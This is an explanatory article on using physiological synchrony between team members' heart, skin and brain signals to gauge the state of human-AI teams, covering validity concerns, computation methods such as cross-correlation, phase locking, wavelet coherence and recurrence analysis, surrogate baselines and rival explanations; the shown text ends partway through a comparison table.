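# Physiological synchrony as a measure of how human-AI teams are working

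## What physiological synchrony is and why it is proposed for human-AI teams

Physiological synchrony is statistical similarity over time between bodily signals from two or more people. The signals can come from the heart, skin or brain. Synchrony between brain signals is called inter-brain synchrony, and recording several brains at once is called hyperscanning. In *A Research Framework to Develop a Real-Time Synchrony Index*, a plan for monitoring astronaut crews, Nemmi, Chabani and colleagues also count complementary changes as synchrony, such as one person's signal falling whenever another's rises. The term does not imply any particular cause. Two people's hearts may speed up together because they are coordinating or because they are climbing the same stairs. Researchers have proposed using synchrony to measure how well a team is working in real time, and some now propose it for teams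 that include an AI.

A search-and-rescue exercise shows what such a gauge would be for. Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, sent two people and a navigator through a virtual two-storey building with fires, toxic gas and 16 victims. The mission commander led the team and logged victims. The safety officer watched a gas reading and said which areas were safe to enter. The navigator gave directions only when one of the others asked. In some trials the navigator was a researcher posing as a participant. In others it was a robot that a hidden experimenter controlled without the participants' knowledge, choosing its lines from a pre-recorded list. This is known as a Wizard of Oz study. Each search lasted three minutes.

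During those three minutes, a supervisor outside the building would want to know whether the commander is ignoring good directions because they come from a robot, whether the safety officer has stopped paying attention, and whether the two still agree on which rooms they have covered. The supervisor can't learn this from the final count of victims, which also comes too late for anyone to help.

### Teams, team states and the input-process-output model

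Zhecheva, Groen and colleagues (2026), in *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness*, define a team as at least two individuals with a shared goal and specified roles who work interdependently and adapt to a changing situation. The definition that *Human–Autonomy Teaming* takes from management research also requires members to interact socially and to belong to a larger organisation that sets their objectives. Software can fill a role and depend on other members' work, but it is much less clear that it interacts socially. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves the word "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, with some social bonding as well. For the measurement question, it is enough to define a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems working on interdependent parts of a shared task.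 The search team would have met this definition if the robot had been real.

Team state means the current condition of a team, such as its coordination, workload, trust or cohesion, as distinct from its final result. The word "state" comes from engineering. In *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*, a US Army report, Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020) explain it as the set of variables that suffices to describe how a system responds to its inputs. For a robot, these might be position, orientation and their rates of change. The researchers argue that fatigue, stress, workload and trust play the same role for a person, but that observers cannot measure them directly and have to infer them from behaviour and physiology. Cognitive load belongs to an individual. Micek, Warnke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capturing Team Cognition*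 that coordination, by contrast, emerges only at the level of the team. Averaging two people's workload therefore may not reveal how well they are coordinating, which is the main reason for looking at the relation between their physiological signals.

Team researchers place these conditions in the input-process-output model, which Joseph McGrath introduced and Richard Hackman and Charles Morris later refined. Inputs are what the team starts with, including the members' skills and traits, the team's structure and the demands of the task. Processes are what members do together, such as the commander asking for directions or the safety officer reporting gas. Outputs include the objective result (victims found) and the affective one (how members feel about the team afterwards). Later versions expanded the middle category, processes, to include conditions that are not actions, such as trust, cohesion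 and the shared belief that the team can succeed. In these versions, outputs also feed back as inputs, so a team that finds few victims may begin its next search with less trust.

Team state is in the middle of this model. In the version Nemmi and colleagues draw, physiological synchrony has no direct link to performance and affects it only through its connections with how members think and behave. They also expect the direction of this effect to depend on the task. Synchrony should help in a joint decision but may hurt in the creative phase of brainstorming, where members need to think differently from one another. If they are right, a supervisor cannot treat high synchrony as a good sign without knowing what the team is doing at that moment.

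### The signals

Heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance are autonomic signals, which means the involuntary nervous system controls them. Its sympathetic branch raises arousal under stress or effort, and its parasympathetic branch calms the body.

Both branches act on the heart. Electrodes on the chest or limbs pick up an electrical spike at each beat, and many wearable devices estimate the timing of beats optically through the skin. Heart rate rises with stress and arousal, but also with exercise. It can change from one beat to the next, but a full rise and recovery takes longer. Zhecheva and colleagues class cardiac measures among the slower signals.

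Heart rate variability is the fluctuation in the gaps between beats. Neubauer and colleagues give a pooled average gap of 926 milliseconds, with a typical standard deviation of about 50. Part of the fluctuation follows breathing, because the heart speeds up on the in-breath and slows on the out-breath. Variability tends to fall under stress. It rises both when people regulate their emotions and when they are tired, so a high value is ambiguous. It is also slow to measure. Analysts commonly compute it over a window of, say, five minutes, and its lower-frequency part needs at least four minutes of recording, which is longer than one of the searches in the virtual building.

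Skin conductance measures how easily a small current passes across the skin, which depends on sweat. Only the sympathetic nervous system drives it, so it is a fairly clean measure of arousal. The signal combines a slowly drifting level with quick responses to events. A response begins one to four seconds after an event, takes another one to three seconds to peak, and needs two to ten seconds to fall halfway back. One to three responses a minute occur with no identifiable trigger. An analyst cannot tell from the response alone whether it reflects attention, anxiety or anger, and so has to know what was happening when it occurred.

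Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp with millisecond resolution. Analysts usually split the signal into frequency bands and link each band to mental activity, but the links are loose. For example, more power in the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second) can mean either inattention or strongly selective attention. The signal is weak, and blinks, facial muscles and nearby electrical equipment contaminate it.

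Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head to estimate changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated blood near the brain's surface. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) write in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* that it locates activity better than EEG, requires no gel and can run wirelessly, so the wearer can move almost freely. It is slower than EEG because blood flow responds to neural activity over several seconds, and the light does not reach deeper regions of the brain.

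These speeds limit what synchrony in each signal could show. EEG could in principle register a misunderstanding that lasts two seconds, whereas heart rate variability could at best show that a team has spent the last several minutes under strain.

### Why researchers want an alternative to questionnaires and observers

Most knowledge of team states comes from asking members or watching them. Questionnaires given after a task depend on memory. Researchers can instead interrupt the task to quiz people on what they know, but Zhecheva and colleagues warn that the interruption may change the awareness it is supposed to measure. People may also adjust their answers to look good, a weakness that *Exploring objective measures for assessing team performance in healthcare* attributes to self-reports and peer assessments. The same article reports that trained observers' ratings can be reliable when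 they use a standardised tool. The objection to using observers is mainly the labour involved. Micek and colleagues call hand-coding audio and video onerous and doubt that it would scale to large organisations. Performance scores reveal a problem only after performance has dropped.

Several fields want a continuous measure of how teams are working. The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme to give military instructors objective, automatic assessments of teams in simulation training, and *Bio-behavioral Team Dynamics Measurement System* (Yadav, Bracken and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for it. In medicine, where trainees now wait for a debriefing, *Physiological team dynamics explored* presents synchrony as a possible source of real-time feedback. Space agencies perhaps have the clearest need, because a controller who hears less from a crew has little else to judge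 it by. Nemmi and colleagues cite a review of simulated missions in which crews talked to mission control much less as time went on, and in which every mission reported at least one conflict by day 90 or by 40% of its length.

The need to track trust is another reason to propose physiological synchrony for human-AI teams. People can trust an AI agent too much and stop checking it, or trust it too little and ignore useful help. The right amount of trust changes with the agent's ability at the task. Eloy and colleagues accept that experiments need periodic surveys, but argue that a working system needs a continuous measure that doesn't disrupt the team. Mehta argues more broadly in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How do robots impact search-and-rescue teamwork?* that "we need to modify and expand how we measure teamwork."

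However, the case against questionnaires is weaker than it can sound, because specific questions can detect differences that general ones miss. In the search exercise, ratings of trust in the team as a whole did not change when the robot replaced the human navigator, but the commanders reported trusting the robot less than the human, although both gave the same information. Physiological measurement also takes effort, even when it is described as unobtrusive. Spenceley and Mehta fitted each participant with a 32-electrode cap and conductive gel, and Nemmi and colleagues concede that someone still has to inspect EEG recordings by eye to clean them, which makes live use difficult.

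### Oversight and the chain of claims

Human oversight means that the person responsible for a system can see how it is working, judge whether it is working properly, and step in when it is not. Some laws require parts of this, as the later section on privacy and law discusses. In a human-AI team, the supervisor has to watch both what the AI does and whether the people around it are in a condition to notice its mistakes. The supervisor can use logs and outputs to check the AI, but synchrony could provide information only about the people.

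Neubauer and colleagues list possible responses when a bodily signal crosses a threshold: an alert, a change in how the AI communicates, a transfer of tasks to another teammate, or an adjustment of the AI's autonomy. Only some of these are oversight in the sense above, because an alert leaves the judgement to a person, while an automatic change of autonomy does not.

The proposal to oversee human-AI teams in this way rests on five claims:

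1. Researchers can measure synchrony reliably, so that the same team in the same condition gives about the same value twice.
2. Synchrony tracks team state.
3. It still tracks team state when one of the members is an AI.
4. It adds to what a supervisor already knows from cheaper sources, such as speech, task logs or a short questionnaire.
5. Collecting it is acceptable, both to the workers who wear the sensors and in law.

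Synchrony need only be reliable and linked to team state to be useful in a laboratory, but a supervisor needs all five claims to hold.

The basic difficulty with the claim about AI members is that an AI has no heartbeat, sweat glands or scalp. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had two people steer a virtual spacecraft with a supposed AI called Alice, and collected brain and eye signals from the two people only. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs whose signals an analyst can compare, so three people give three pairs. Replacing one of them with an AI leaves only one pair. One person working with an AI gives no pairs, so physiological synchrony is undefined.

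When a team still includes two or more people, synchrony describes how they respond while working with the AI, which may be useful to know. It does not describe the AI or how well the AI and the people fit together. Two operators who both trust a faulty AI navigator could be calm, attentive and closely synchronised while it leads them away from the victims.

### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity, and the evidence on synchrony is easier to judge when four of them are considered separately.

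Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure and not something else. Huang, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological and Semantic Patterns in Medical Teams Using an Intelligent Tutoring System*, followed four pairs as they diagnosed a virtual patient. Synchrony peaked in the successful pairs when they discovered something together, and in the unsuccessful pairs when they were unsure together. Four pairs are weak evidence, but the example shows a problem for construct validity, since the same peak accompanied opposite states. Neubauer and colleagues explain that one mental state can affect several signals and one signal can respond to several states, so a bodily response that has accompanied stress in the past does not establish that a person is stressed now. They recommend combining signals. Zhecheva and colleagues reviewed 52 studies and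 likewise concluded that no single unobtrusive measure captures team coordination as a whole.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. *Neuroergonomics evaluation of teamwork in a fast-paced communication and shared decision-making task* compares inter-brain synchrony in 24 pairs with teamwork ratings that independent observers made from video. If synchrony measures collaboration, it should be either consistently higher or consistently lower in the better-rated pairs. This kind of test is somewhat awkward because it judges synchrony against questionnaires and observer ratings, the measures it is meant to improve on. Nemmi and colleagues acknowledge that any validation study will still need questionnaires as its ground truth.

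Predictive validity is the ability to forecast an outcome. In the search exercise, teams with higher inter-brain synchrony found fewer victims, the reverse of what most people would guess from the word "synchrony". The regression accounted for 18% of the variation in the number of victims found. This result is preliminary, as Spenceley and Mehta describe their study as exploratory and did not correct for running multiple significance tests. It shows only an association, because the synchrony and victim counts came from the same searches. To show that synchrony can forecast performance, a study would need to test whether synchrony early in a search predicts what the team finds later.

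Incremental validity is what a measure adds to prediction beyond simpler measures. Spenceley and Mehta entered synchrony and team-trust ratings into the same regression, and only synchrony predicted the number of victims found. That counts in its favour, but a general trust rating is a weak comparison. The researchers also timed how long each team stood still to discuss its next move, which averaged about six seconds with the robot and one second with the human navigator. They did not include these times in the regression, so it is unclear whether recording EEG from two people would give a supervisor more information than timing the pauses.

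## How synchrony is computed from recordings

The sensors on two people start at different moments, and their signals contain blinks, dropped readings and electrical hum as well as the activity of interest. The analyst therefore cleans the recordings and puts them on a common clock and sampling rate. The analyst then cuts them into windows, computes a synchrony score for each window, and compares the scores with those from artificial data that contain no interaction. Each step involves choices that can change the result.

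### Cleaning, resampling and windowing

Micek and colleagues recorded EEG from 12 teams of three or four students, split between the United States and Germany, who spent an hour designing a virtual escape room over a video call. Each student wore eight electrodes that took 250 readings a second, and software on a shared network time-stamped every stream. The researchers kept only frequencies between 0.1 and 40 Hz to remove slow drift and mains hum, dropped a few very noisy electrodes, and cut the recordings to the length of the shortest one.

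A filter like this leaves blinks in the data, because blinks fall inside the range it keeps. A common remedy is independent component analysis, which splits a recording into sources so that the analyst can delete those that look like blinks or muscle activity. Marriott Haresign, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the temporal dynamics of inter-personal neural entrainment*, warn that this method is not enough on its own when people move a lot.

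Much of the unwanted signal in fNIRS occurs at known frequencies. *Quantification of inter-brain coupling* (Hakim, De Felice and colleagues, 2023) puts the heartbeat at about 1.3 Hz, breathing at 0.25 Hz and slow waves in blood pressure at 0.09 Hz. The brain's response to a task is typically closer to 0.025 Hz, or one cycle every 40 seconds. If the analyst picks a frequency range that includes breathing, two people who breathe in step could appear to have synchronised brains.

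Heart rate needs less cleaning, but a team score still depends on every member's sensor. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) lost 12 of their 58 groups because at least one member's signal broke off. They standardised the remaining heart rates by subtracting each person's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that they could compare changes in heart rate between people whose hearts normally beat at different speeds.

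Resampling to a common rate can also affect the result. *Development of a Synchronization Coefficient for Biosocial Interactions in Groups and Teams* (Guastello and Peressini, 2017) plots the skin conductance of five people playing an emergency-response board game, first at 120 readings per second and then at one per second. The similarity between players is still visible at the lower rate but less pronounced.

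Synchrony may come and go during a task, so analysts usually compute it over short stretches of the recording, called windows. A long window can hide a brief loss of coordination, and a short one may contain too few readings for a stable estimate. Sharika and colleagues found that their heart rate measures were unreliable in windows of fewer than 68 readings, or about two and a quarter minutes at one reading every two seconds. A three-minute search in the virtual building would fit only one such window unless the windows overlapped.

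Overlapping windows give more frequent scores. Gupta, Suttkus and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic State‐Based Framework for Quantifying Triadic Autonomic Synchrony During Group Decision‐Making*, used 60-second windows that moved forward one second at a time, producing a new score every second. But neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 seconds, so the score responds slowly to a sudden change. Sixty seconds is also well short of the four minutes needed to measure the lower-frequency part of heart rate variability.

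### Lagged cross-correlation

Hakim and colleagues counted 27 methods of scoring synchrony in 215 hyperscanning studies. The simplest is correlation, which measures how closely two signals rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. Lagged cross-correlation repeats the calculation after shifting one signal in time. For signals A and B and a shift of *k* steps:

r(k) = Σ (Aₜ − Ā)(Bₜ₊ₖ − B̄) / √[ Σ (Aₜ − Ā)² × Σ (Bₜ₊ₖ − B̄)² ]

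The bars stand for means, and the sums run over the readings that still overlap after the shift. Suppose two people have these heart rates at six successive steps:

A = 70, 72, 75, 73, 71, 70

B = 80, 81, 83, 85, 83, 81

A and B both rise and then fall, but A peaks at the third step and B at the fourth. With no shift, the top of the fraction is 11.17 and the bottom is √(18.83 × 16.83) = 17.80, so the correlation is about 0.63. Reading B one step later pairs A's first five values with B's last five, and the correlation becomes 12.4 / √(14.8 × 11.2), or about 0.96. Reading A one step later instead gives −0.49.

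The high value suggests that A leads B by one step, but the same pattern would appear if both people reacted to the same alarm and B's heart responded more slowly.

The analyst has to decide which lags to try and how to combine the resulting correlations. *Reduced nonverbal interpersonal synchrony in autism spectrum disorder independent of partner diagnosis*, a study of movement in conversation, shifted the signals by up to five seconds in either direction in steps of 0.1 seconds, which gave 101 correlations for every 30-second segment. The study then applied Fisher's *z*, a transformation that makes correlations suitable for averaging, and combined the absolute values, so two people who consistently move in opposite directions count as synchronised. Other analysts keep only the highest correlation in each window. This raises the score even for unrelated signals, because one of many lags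 will usually fit fairly well by chance.

### Phase locking value

The phase of a rhythm is its position in the cycle, expressed as an angle. Phase locking value measures whether the difference between two people's phases stays constant, regardless of how strong the rhythms are. If φₜ and ψₜ are the two phases at reading *t*, and the window holds *T* readings:

PLV = | (1/T) Σ exp(i(φₜ − ψₜ)) |

Each term in the sum is an arrow of length one whose angle is the phase difference. The formula averages the arrows, and its value is the length of that average. If one rhythm is always 60 degrees ahead of the other, all the arrows point the same way and the value is 1. If the differences are spread evenly around the circle, the arrows cancel out and the value is 0. If half the differences are 0 degrees and half are 90, the value is 0.71. Researchers can also average across repeated trials, which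 shows whether an event produces the same phase difference each time.

The window must be long enough to distinguish true locking from two rhythms that happen to have similar speeds. Suppose two people's unrelated alpha rhythms run at 10 Hz and 10.2 Hz. In one second they drift apart by only 72 degrees, which gives a phase locking value of about 0.94. Over five seconds they drift through a full circle and the value falls to zero. Marriott Haresign and colleagues think this problem is smaller in practice, because real brain rhythms speed up and slow down at random. They still recommend checking the value against recordings scrambled in time.

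### Wavelet coherence

Wavelet coherence looks for rhythms that two signals share and shows when they share them. About 90 of the studies in Hakim and colleagues' review used it, nearly all with fNIRS. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation. The analyst slides it along each recording, stretching it to match different frequencies, and obtains a number for each frequency and moment that contains both the strength and the phase of the rhythm. If these numbers are *a* for one person and *b* for the other, coherence at frequency *f* and time *t* is:

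C(f, t) = | ⟨a × conj(b)⟩ |² / ( ⟨|a|²⟩ × ⟨|b|²⟩ )

Here conj(*b*) is *b* with its phase reversed, so the phase of *a* times conj(*b*) is the phase difference between the two people. The angle brackets mean averaging over nearby times and frequencies. Without it, the result would be 1 everywhere. Coherence is close to 1 when both people have the same rhythm with a steady delay of any length between them, and close to 0 when the timing between them keeps changing.

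Slow rhythms need long recordings. A three-minute search contains only four and a half cycles of a 0.025 Hz rhythm, and the estimates near the beginning and end are unreliable because the wavelet extends beyond the data.

The choice of frequency range also leaves room for bias. Some researchers compared task and rest at every frequency and then based their analysis on the frequencies that differed. Hakim and colleagues warn that this uses the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. They suggest taking the range from an independent source or registering it in advance. Twelve of the 119 fNIRS studies they reviewed did not report which frequencies they examined. Averaging over all frequencies avoids the choice, but Hudson, Wiltshire and Atzmueller (2022) point out in *multiSyncPy* that it can let noise dominate, because random noise affects every frequency and the meaningful signal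 may occupy only a few.

Coherence and phase locking value can also give conflicting results for the same pair. Hakim and colleagues note that two signals can share a strong frequency without being phase-locked, or be phase-locked without sharing one, and that it is unclear which result should count as synchrony.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. It uses entropy, *H*, which is higher when a signal is harder to predict:

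I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H(A, B) is the entropy of the two signals taken together. Suppose two people each spend half the time in high arousal and half in low arousal. If their states are unrelated, the mutual information is zero. If their states always match or are always opposite, it is one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Mutual information can pick up curved and irregular relationships that correlation misses, but it does not show whether the signals move together or in opposite directions.

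Entropy depends on probabilities, which the analyst has to estimate from a limited recording. Micek and colleagues treated each student's eight electrodes as a single point with eight coordinates, and estimated mutual information from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. They used five neighbours. Using fewer makes the estimate more erratic, while using more makes it more biased.

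### Pairs and whole teams

The usual versions of these four methods compare two people at a time. For a larger team, analysts commonly score every pair and take the average. *Physiological Synchrony Predict Task Performance and Negative Emotional State*, for example, averaged the cross-correlations of the three pairs in each three-person team.

An average can hide divisions within a team. A three-person team whose pairs all correlate at 0.5 has the same average as a team where two members correlate at 0.9 and the third correlates at 0.3 with each of them. A supervisor would probably want to know about the second case, since the third member may be drifting away from the group. Wallot, Roepstorff and Mønster (2016), in *Multidimensional Recurrence Quantification Analysis (MdRQA) for the Analysis of Multidimensional Time-Series*, also raise a statistical objection. If the first person's signal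 follows the second's, and the second's follows the third's, then the first and third will probably correlate too, so the three pairs provide less evidence than three independent measurements would.

Other methods score the whole team at once. One labels each person's signal low, medium or high at each moment and measures the entropy of the combined labels, because a synchronised team should pass through fewer combinations. The number of possible combinations rises from 27 for three people to 729 for six, so Hudson and colleagues caution that larger teams need very long recordings. Recurrence analysis, another whole-team method, does not use these labels.

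### Recurrence analysis

Recurrence analysis, or MdRQA in the version for several signals, treats the team as one moving point. Each person's signal supplies one coordinate, so two people's heart rates trace a path on a flat surface and three people's trace a path through a room. The analyst counts how often the path comes back close to where it has been. If vᵢ and vⱼ are the team's positions at times *i* and *j*:

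R(i, j) = 1 if the distance between vᵢ and vⱼ is no more than the radius, and 0 otherwise

recurrence rate = number of pairs of times with R = 1 / number of all pairs of times

The six heart rate readings above become the points (70, 80), (72, 81), (75, 83), (73, 85), (71, 83) and (70, 81), which form 15 pairs. The distance between the first two points is √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 beats. With a radius of 2.5 beats, 5 of the 15 pairs are recurrent, a rate of 33%. With a radius of 3 beats, 7 are recurrent and the rate is 47%. The team looks considerably more synchronised with the larger radius, even though the readings are the same.

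Recurrence also differs somewhat from synchrony. Shifting B's readings three steps later, with the last three wrapping round to the front, gives 85, 83, 81, 80, 81, 83. This changes the correlation with A from 0.63 to −0.66, but the recurrence rate with a radius of 3 beats is still 47%. Recurrence analysis therefore does not show whether two heart rates rise together or move in opposite directions. Hudson and colleagues add that a team at rest can have high recurrence with little synchrony, because nobody's signal is changing much.

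The analyst has to set three parameters.

**Time delay and embedding dimension.** A team's heart rates can reach the same values at two different times but be changing in different directions. In the example, both hearts are speeding up at step 2 and slowing down at step 5, yet the points for these steps are only 2.2 beats apart. Embedding adds delayed copies of each signal as extra coordinates. The time delay is the gap between copies, and the embedding dimension is the number of coordinates used to rebuild the path. If each point also includes the next reading of A and B, steps 2 and 5 are 5.8 beats apart and no longer count as recurrent.

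Sharika and colleagues chose the delay at which a signal and its delayed copy first have the least mutual information, so that the copy adds new information. To choose the dimension, they looked for false neighbours, which are points that seem close only because a coordinate is missing, just as two aircraft at different heights can overlap on a map. The analyst adds coordinates until the false neighbours disappear or their number levels off. In Sharika and colleagues' data, the dimension ranged from 3 to 13. Micek and colleagues found that they needed no delayed copies because they already had eight signals per person.

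**Radius.** Extra coordinates push points further apart. In the example, none of the ten pairs of embedded points lies within the radius of 3 beats, so the recurrence rate drops from 47% to zero. Wallot and colleagues show that for random signals the average distance grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. The analyst must correct for this growth before comparing a three-person team with a four-person one.

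There is no agreed way to set the radius. Hudson and colleagues suggest adjusting it until 1% to 5% of points are recurrent, whereas Sharika and colleagues adjusted it for each group until 10% were. Micek and colleagues picked the radius that best separated their recordings from artificial ones, and their 30-second windows then had recurrence rates from 5% to 96%. A reader can't interpret a recurrence rate without knowing the radius. Because Micek and colleagues used the comparison with artificial recordings to choose the radius, that comparison can't also independently test whether synchrony exceeds chance.

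When analysts hold the overall recurrence rate constant, they compare the patterns that the recurrent points form on a grid with time along both axes. A diagonal line means that the team has repeated a sequence of states, and a vertical line means that it has stayed near one state. Determinism is the share of recurrent points on diagonal lines, and laminarity is the share on vertical lines. *Beyond Synchrony* explains that MdRQA cannot show whether one person's signal leads another's, because the grid is symmetrical.

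Wallot and colleagues re-analysed data from three-person teams folding origami boats to test whether a whole-team measure adds anything to individual and pair measures. They used four recurrence measures of skin conductance to account for the number of boats each team built. The measures explained around 10% of the variation when computed for individuals or pairs, and more than 20% in the later sessions when computed for all three people together. This supports using whole-team measures, but it comes from one task, and the researchers fitted and assessed the model on the same teams.

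### The driver-empath model

Guastello and Peressini designed the driver-empath model to show who influences whom. For each pair, it tests whether one person's past improves the prediction of the other's present, after allowing for the second person's own past. In its linear form, with a lag of *j* steps:

Bₙ = β₀ + β₁Bₙ₋ⱼ + β₂Aₙ₋ⱼ

The coefficient β₁ measures how far B's signal follows its own earlier values, and β₂ measures what A's earlier values add. A second equation predicts A from B's earlier values and so measures B's influence on A. The two influences need not match. Guastello and Peressini describe two people watching security cameras in a virtual building. One person's skin conductance tended to rise and fall a few seconds after the other's, while the influence in the opposite direction was dampening. For more volatile signals they use a nonlinear version:

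Bₙ = θ₁ exp(θ₂Bₙ₋ⱼ) + exp(θ₃Aₙ₋ⱼ)

Here θ₃ measures A's influence. A team of three has six such influences, and a team of four has twelve. The model arranges them in a grid and adds them up. The driver is the person with the largest total influence on the others, and the empath is the person whom the others influence most. A final regression tests how well the influences among the rest of the team predict those on the empath. Its result, S_E, is the team's synchrony score and is analogous to *R*², the share of variation that a regression explains. Marquette University's *SyncCalc* program calculates S_E from a grid that the user supplies.

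In Guastello and Peressini's simulations, the distribution of S_E did not depend on team size for teams of up to 16. Real recordings have been harder to score. When Micek and colleagues applied one nonlinear version to 30-second windows of EEG, the scores ran from −442 to 106, with a median of 0.88, whereas an ordinary *R*² lies between 0 and 1. They also left out two teams with a missing recording, because the model requires data from every member. In the remaining ten teams, scores from one nonlinear version correlated at 0.59 with the quality of the escape room and scores from another at −0.50, so the direction of the relationship depended on the equation used.

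### Surrogate data

Unrelated signals rarely score exactly zero, so analysts need to know what score to expect without interaction. They create surrogate data, which keep some features of the recordings and destroy others, and score them the same way. If 20 of 1,000 surrogates score as high as the real pair, a score that high would occur about 2% of the time in such data. If the analyst tried 101 lags for the real pair and kept the best score, they need to do the same for each surrogate.

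The most intuitive baseline comes from pseudo-pairs. The analyst matches the first person from one pair with the second person from another, so both recordings are real but the two people never met. Thirty pairs yield 870 pseudo-pairs. *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty* used 13,260 pseudo-pairs of heartbeat recordings, matching only people who had done the same task in the same condition and session. This controls for the effect of the task itself, such as everyone's heart speeding up at the start. The baseline can be well above zero. In *Interpersonal physiological synchrony in piano ensemble performance*, the heart rate synchrony score was 0.35 for real duet partners and 0.13 for random pairings.

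Pseudo-pairs do not control for events that only the real partners shared. If an alarm sounded during one session, both people in it would react, but their pseudo-partners would not.

Shuffling keeps a person's own readings but changes their order. Shuffling individual readings makes heart rate change far more abruptly than it really does. Two gradual signals can correlate by chance much more often than two abrupt ones, so comparing real recordings with these shuffled ones is too easy a test to pass. Shuffling longer segments preserves more of the natural movement. *Reduced interpersonal head synchrony in youth at clinical high risk for psychosis* used 100 surrogates made by shuffling segments of head movement, which kept each person's style of moving but broke its timing with the partner's. The analyst can also slide one whole recording along in time, as with B's heart rates above.

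Phase randomisation deals more directly with signals that change gradually. The analyst uses a Fourier transform to break a recording into waves of different frequencies, gives each wave a random starting point, and adds them together again. The new signal, called a surrogate, has the same mix of fast and slow changes, but its peaks fall at different times. *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* used 100 surrogates for each person in every pair and condition. If the real recordings are more synchronised than the surrogates, the smoothness of the signals is unlikely to explain their synchrony.

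Phase randomisation does not control for a shared task, because it also scrambles the moments when the task made both people react. *Aligned bodies, united hearts* used it to check whether the structure of an Islamic prayer could account for the synchrony between worshippers. The test probably cannot do this, because worshippers who bow and stand at the same moments would score higher than phase-randomised data even if they took no notice of one another. Pseudo-pairs of people who performed the same prayer at different times would be a better control, if the analyst lined up their movements.

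*Identification of movement synchrony* cites a comparison of surrogates made from shuffled readings, shuffled segments, sliding and pseudo-pairs, which found that some are stricter than others. A claim that synchrony exceeds chance therefore depends on which surrogates the researchers used. For a team at work, it is useful to use both pseudo-pairs, which control for the common task, and phase-randomised data, which control for the smoothness of the signals.

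The methods differ in what they detect and what data they need. The recording lengths below are rough guides, since none of the methods has a fixed minimum.

| Method | What it detects | Free parameters | Length of recording | More than two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged cross-correlation | Signals that rise and fall together, possibly after a delay | Window length, range of lags, best lag or average, treatment of negative values | Windows several times longer than the largest lag; often 30 seconds for movement | By averaging pairs |
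| Phase locking value | A constant phase difference, regardless of strength | Frequency range, window length or number of trials | Many cycles; several seconds for EEG alpha | By averaging pairs |
| Wavelet coherence | A shared rhythm with steady timing, and when it occurs | Type of wavelet, frequency range, amount of smoothing | Several cycles of the slowest rhythm; minutes for fNIRS | Usually by averaging pairs |
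| Mutual information | Any statistical dependence, but not its direction | Window length, method of estimation, number of neighbours | Many readings, and more as channels are added | Usually by averaging pairs |
| Recurrence analysis (MdRQA) | How often the whole team returns to an earlier state | Time delay, embedding dimension, radius, standardisation | At least 68 readings in one heart rate study, or over two minutes | Yes, but does not show who leads |
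| Driver-empath model | How far each person's past predicts another's present | Lag, sampling rate, linear or nonlinear equation | Enough to estimate every pair's influences; 30-second EEG windows gave some extreme scores | Yes, if every member's recording is complete |

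## What else can produce synchrony: theory, simulations and pseudo-pairs

If two people in a team score well above both pseudo-pairs and phase-randomised recordings, their synchrony is probably not explained by chance or by features of the task that every team shares. They may still not be adjusting to each other. They may have heard the same alarm, walked in step, or become more attentive because they had company. The cause matters because a supervisor who sees the score fall needs to know whether the team has lost coordination or the alarm has merely stopped.

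### Five explanations of a high score

The word "synchrony" suggests mutual adjustment. For example, the safety officer hears strain in the commander's voice, tenses up and answers curtly, which raises the commander's arousal. A related explanation is mutual prediction theory, which *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* calls one of the clearest interpretations of hyperscanning results. Each person both acts and predicts what the partner will do. The brain systems for acting and predicting overlap, so two people who predict each other well should have similar brain activity.

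A shared stimulus can produce similar signals in people who have never met. *Rhythms of interaction* (Hamilton, Southgate and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people watched or listened alone. When people heard the same story, their heart rhythms fluctuated together, mostly over periods of 5 to 10 seconds, and the effect depended on attention. In another experiment, over 100 young adults watched educational videos alone. Their EEG recordings were similar, and the degree of similarity was related to what they learned.

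Shared task demands can have a similar effect without any shared events. Two people doing hard mental arithmetic in different rooms may both have raised heart rates and altered brain rhythms throughout the task, even if their sums are different.

Matched movement, speech or breathing is harder to separate from mutual adjustment. If two people breathe in step, their heart rate variability will be similar. Taking turns in a conversation can also create a slow statistical relationship between two people's brain activity. People who match their pace by watching each other are adjusting to each other, but a video camera would show this without body sensors.

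A high synchrony score can also come from chance or from the equipment. Two unrelated rhythms may happen to run at the same speed, a short window may inflate the score, or electrical noise may reach both people's sensors.

Clay Holroyd's 2022 critique of hyperscanning concentrated on shared causes. *Investigating EEG Interbrain Synchrony* (Cassioli, Bellaert and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper that Holroyd co-wrote, sorts them into three groups. The first is neural entrainment, the similarity that comes from a common outside source, such as a flickering light. The second is motor-induced dependence, in which one person's behaviour drives activity in both brains. If the commander points at a door, the commander's brain controls the arm while the safety officer's brain registers the sight of it. The third is attention, which can strengthen the other two effects. Attention complicates experiments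 that compare working together with working alone, because company usually makes people more engaged. Their brains may then follow the same events more closely without any extra influence between them.

The explanations differ in what they predict for pseudo-pairs, for signals shifted in time, and for people who work side by side without interacting.

| Explanation | Pseudo-pairs who did the same task | Signals shifted in time | Side by side, not interacting |
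|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual adjustment | Score falls to the baseline | Score often peaks at a short delay, and the leader may change | Score falls |
| Same stimulus | Score stays high if the events came at the same times in every session, and falls if they did not | Score peaks near zero delay, or at a fixed delay if one person reacts more slowly | Score stays high |
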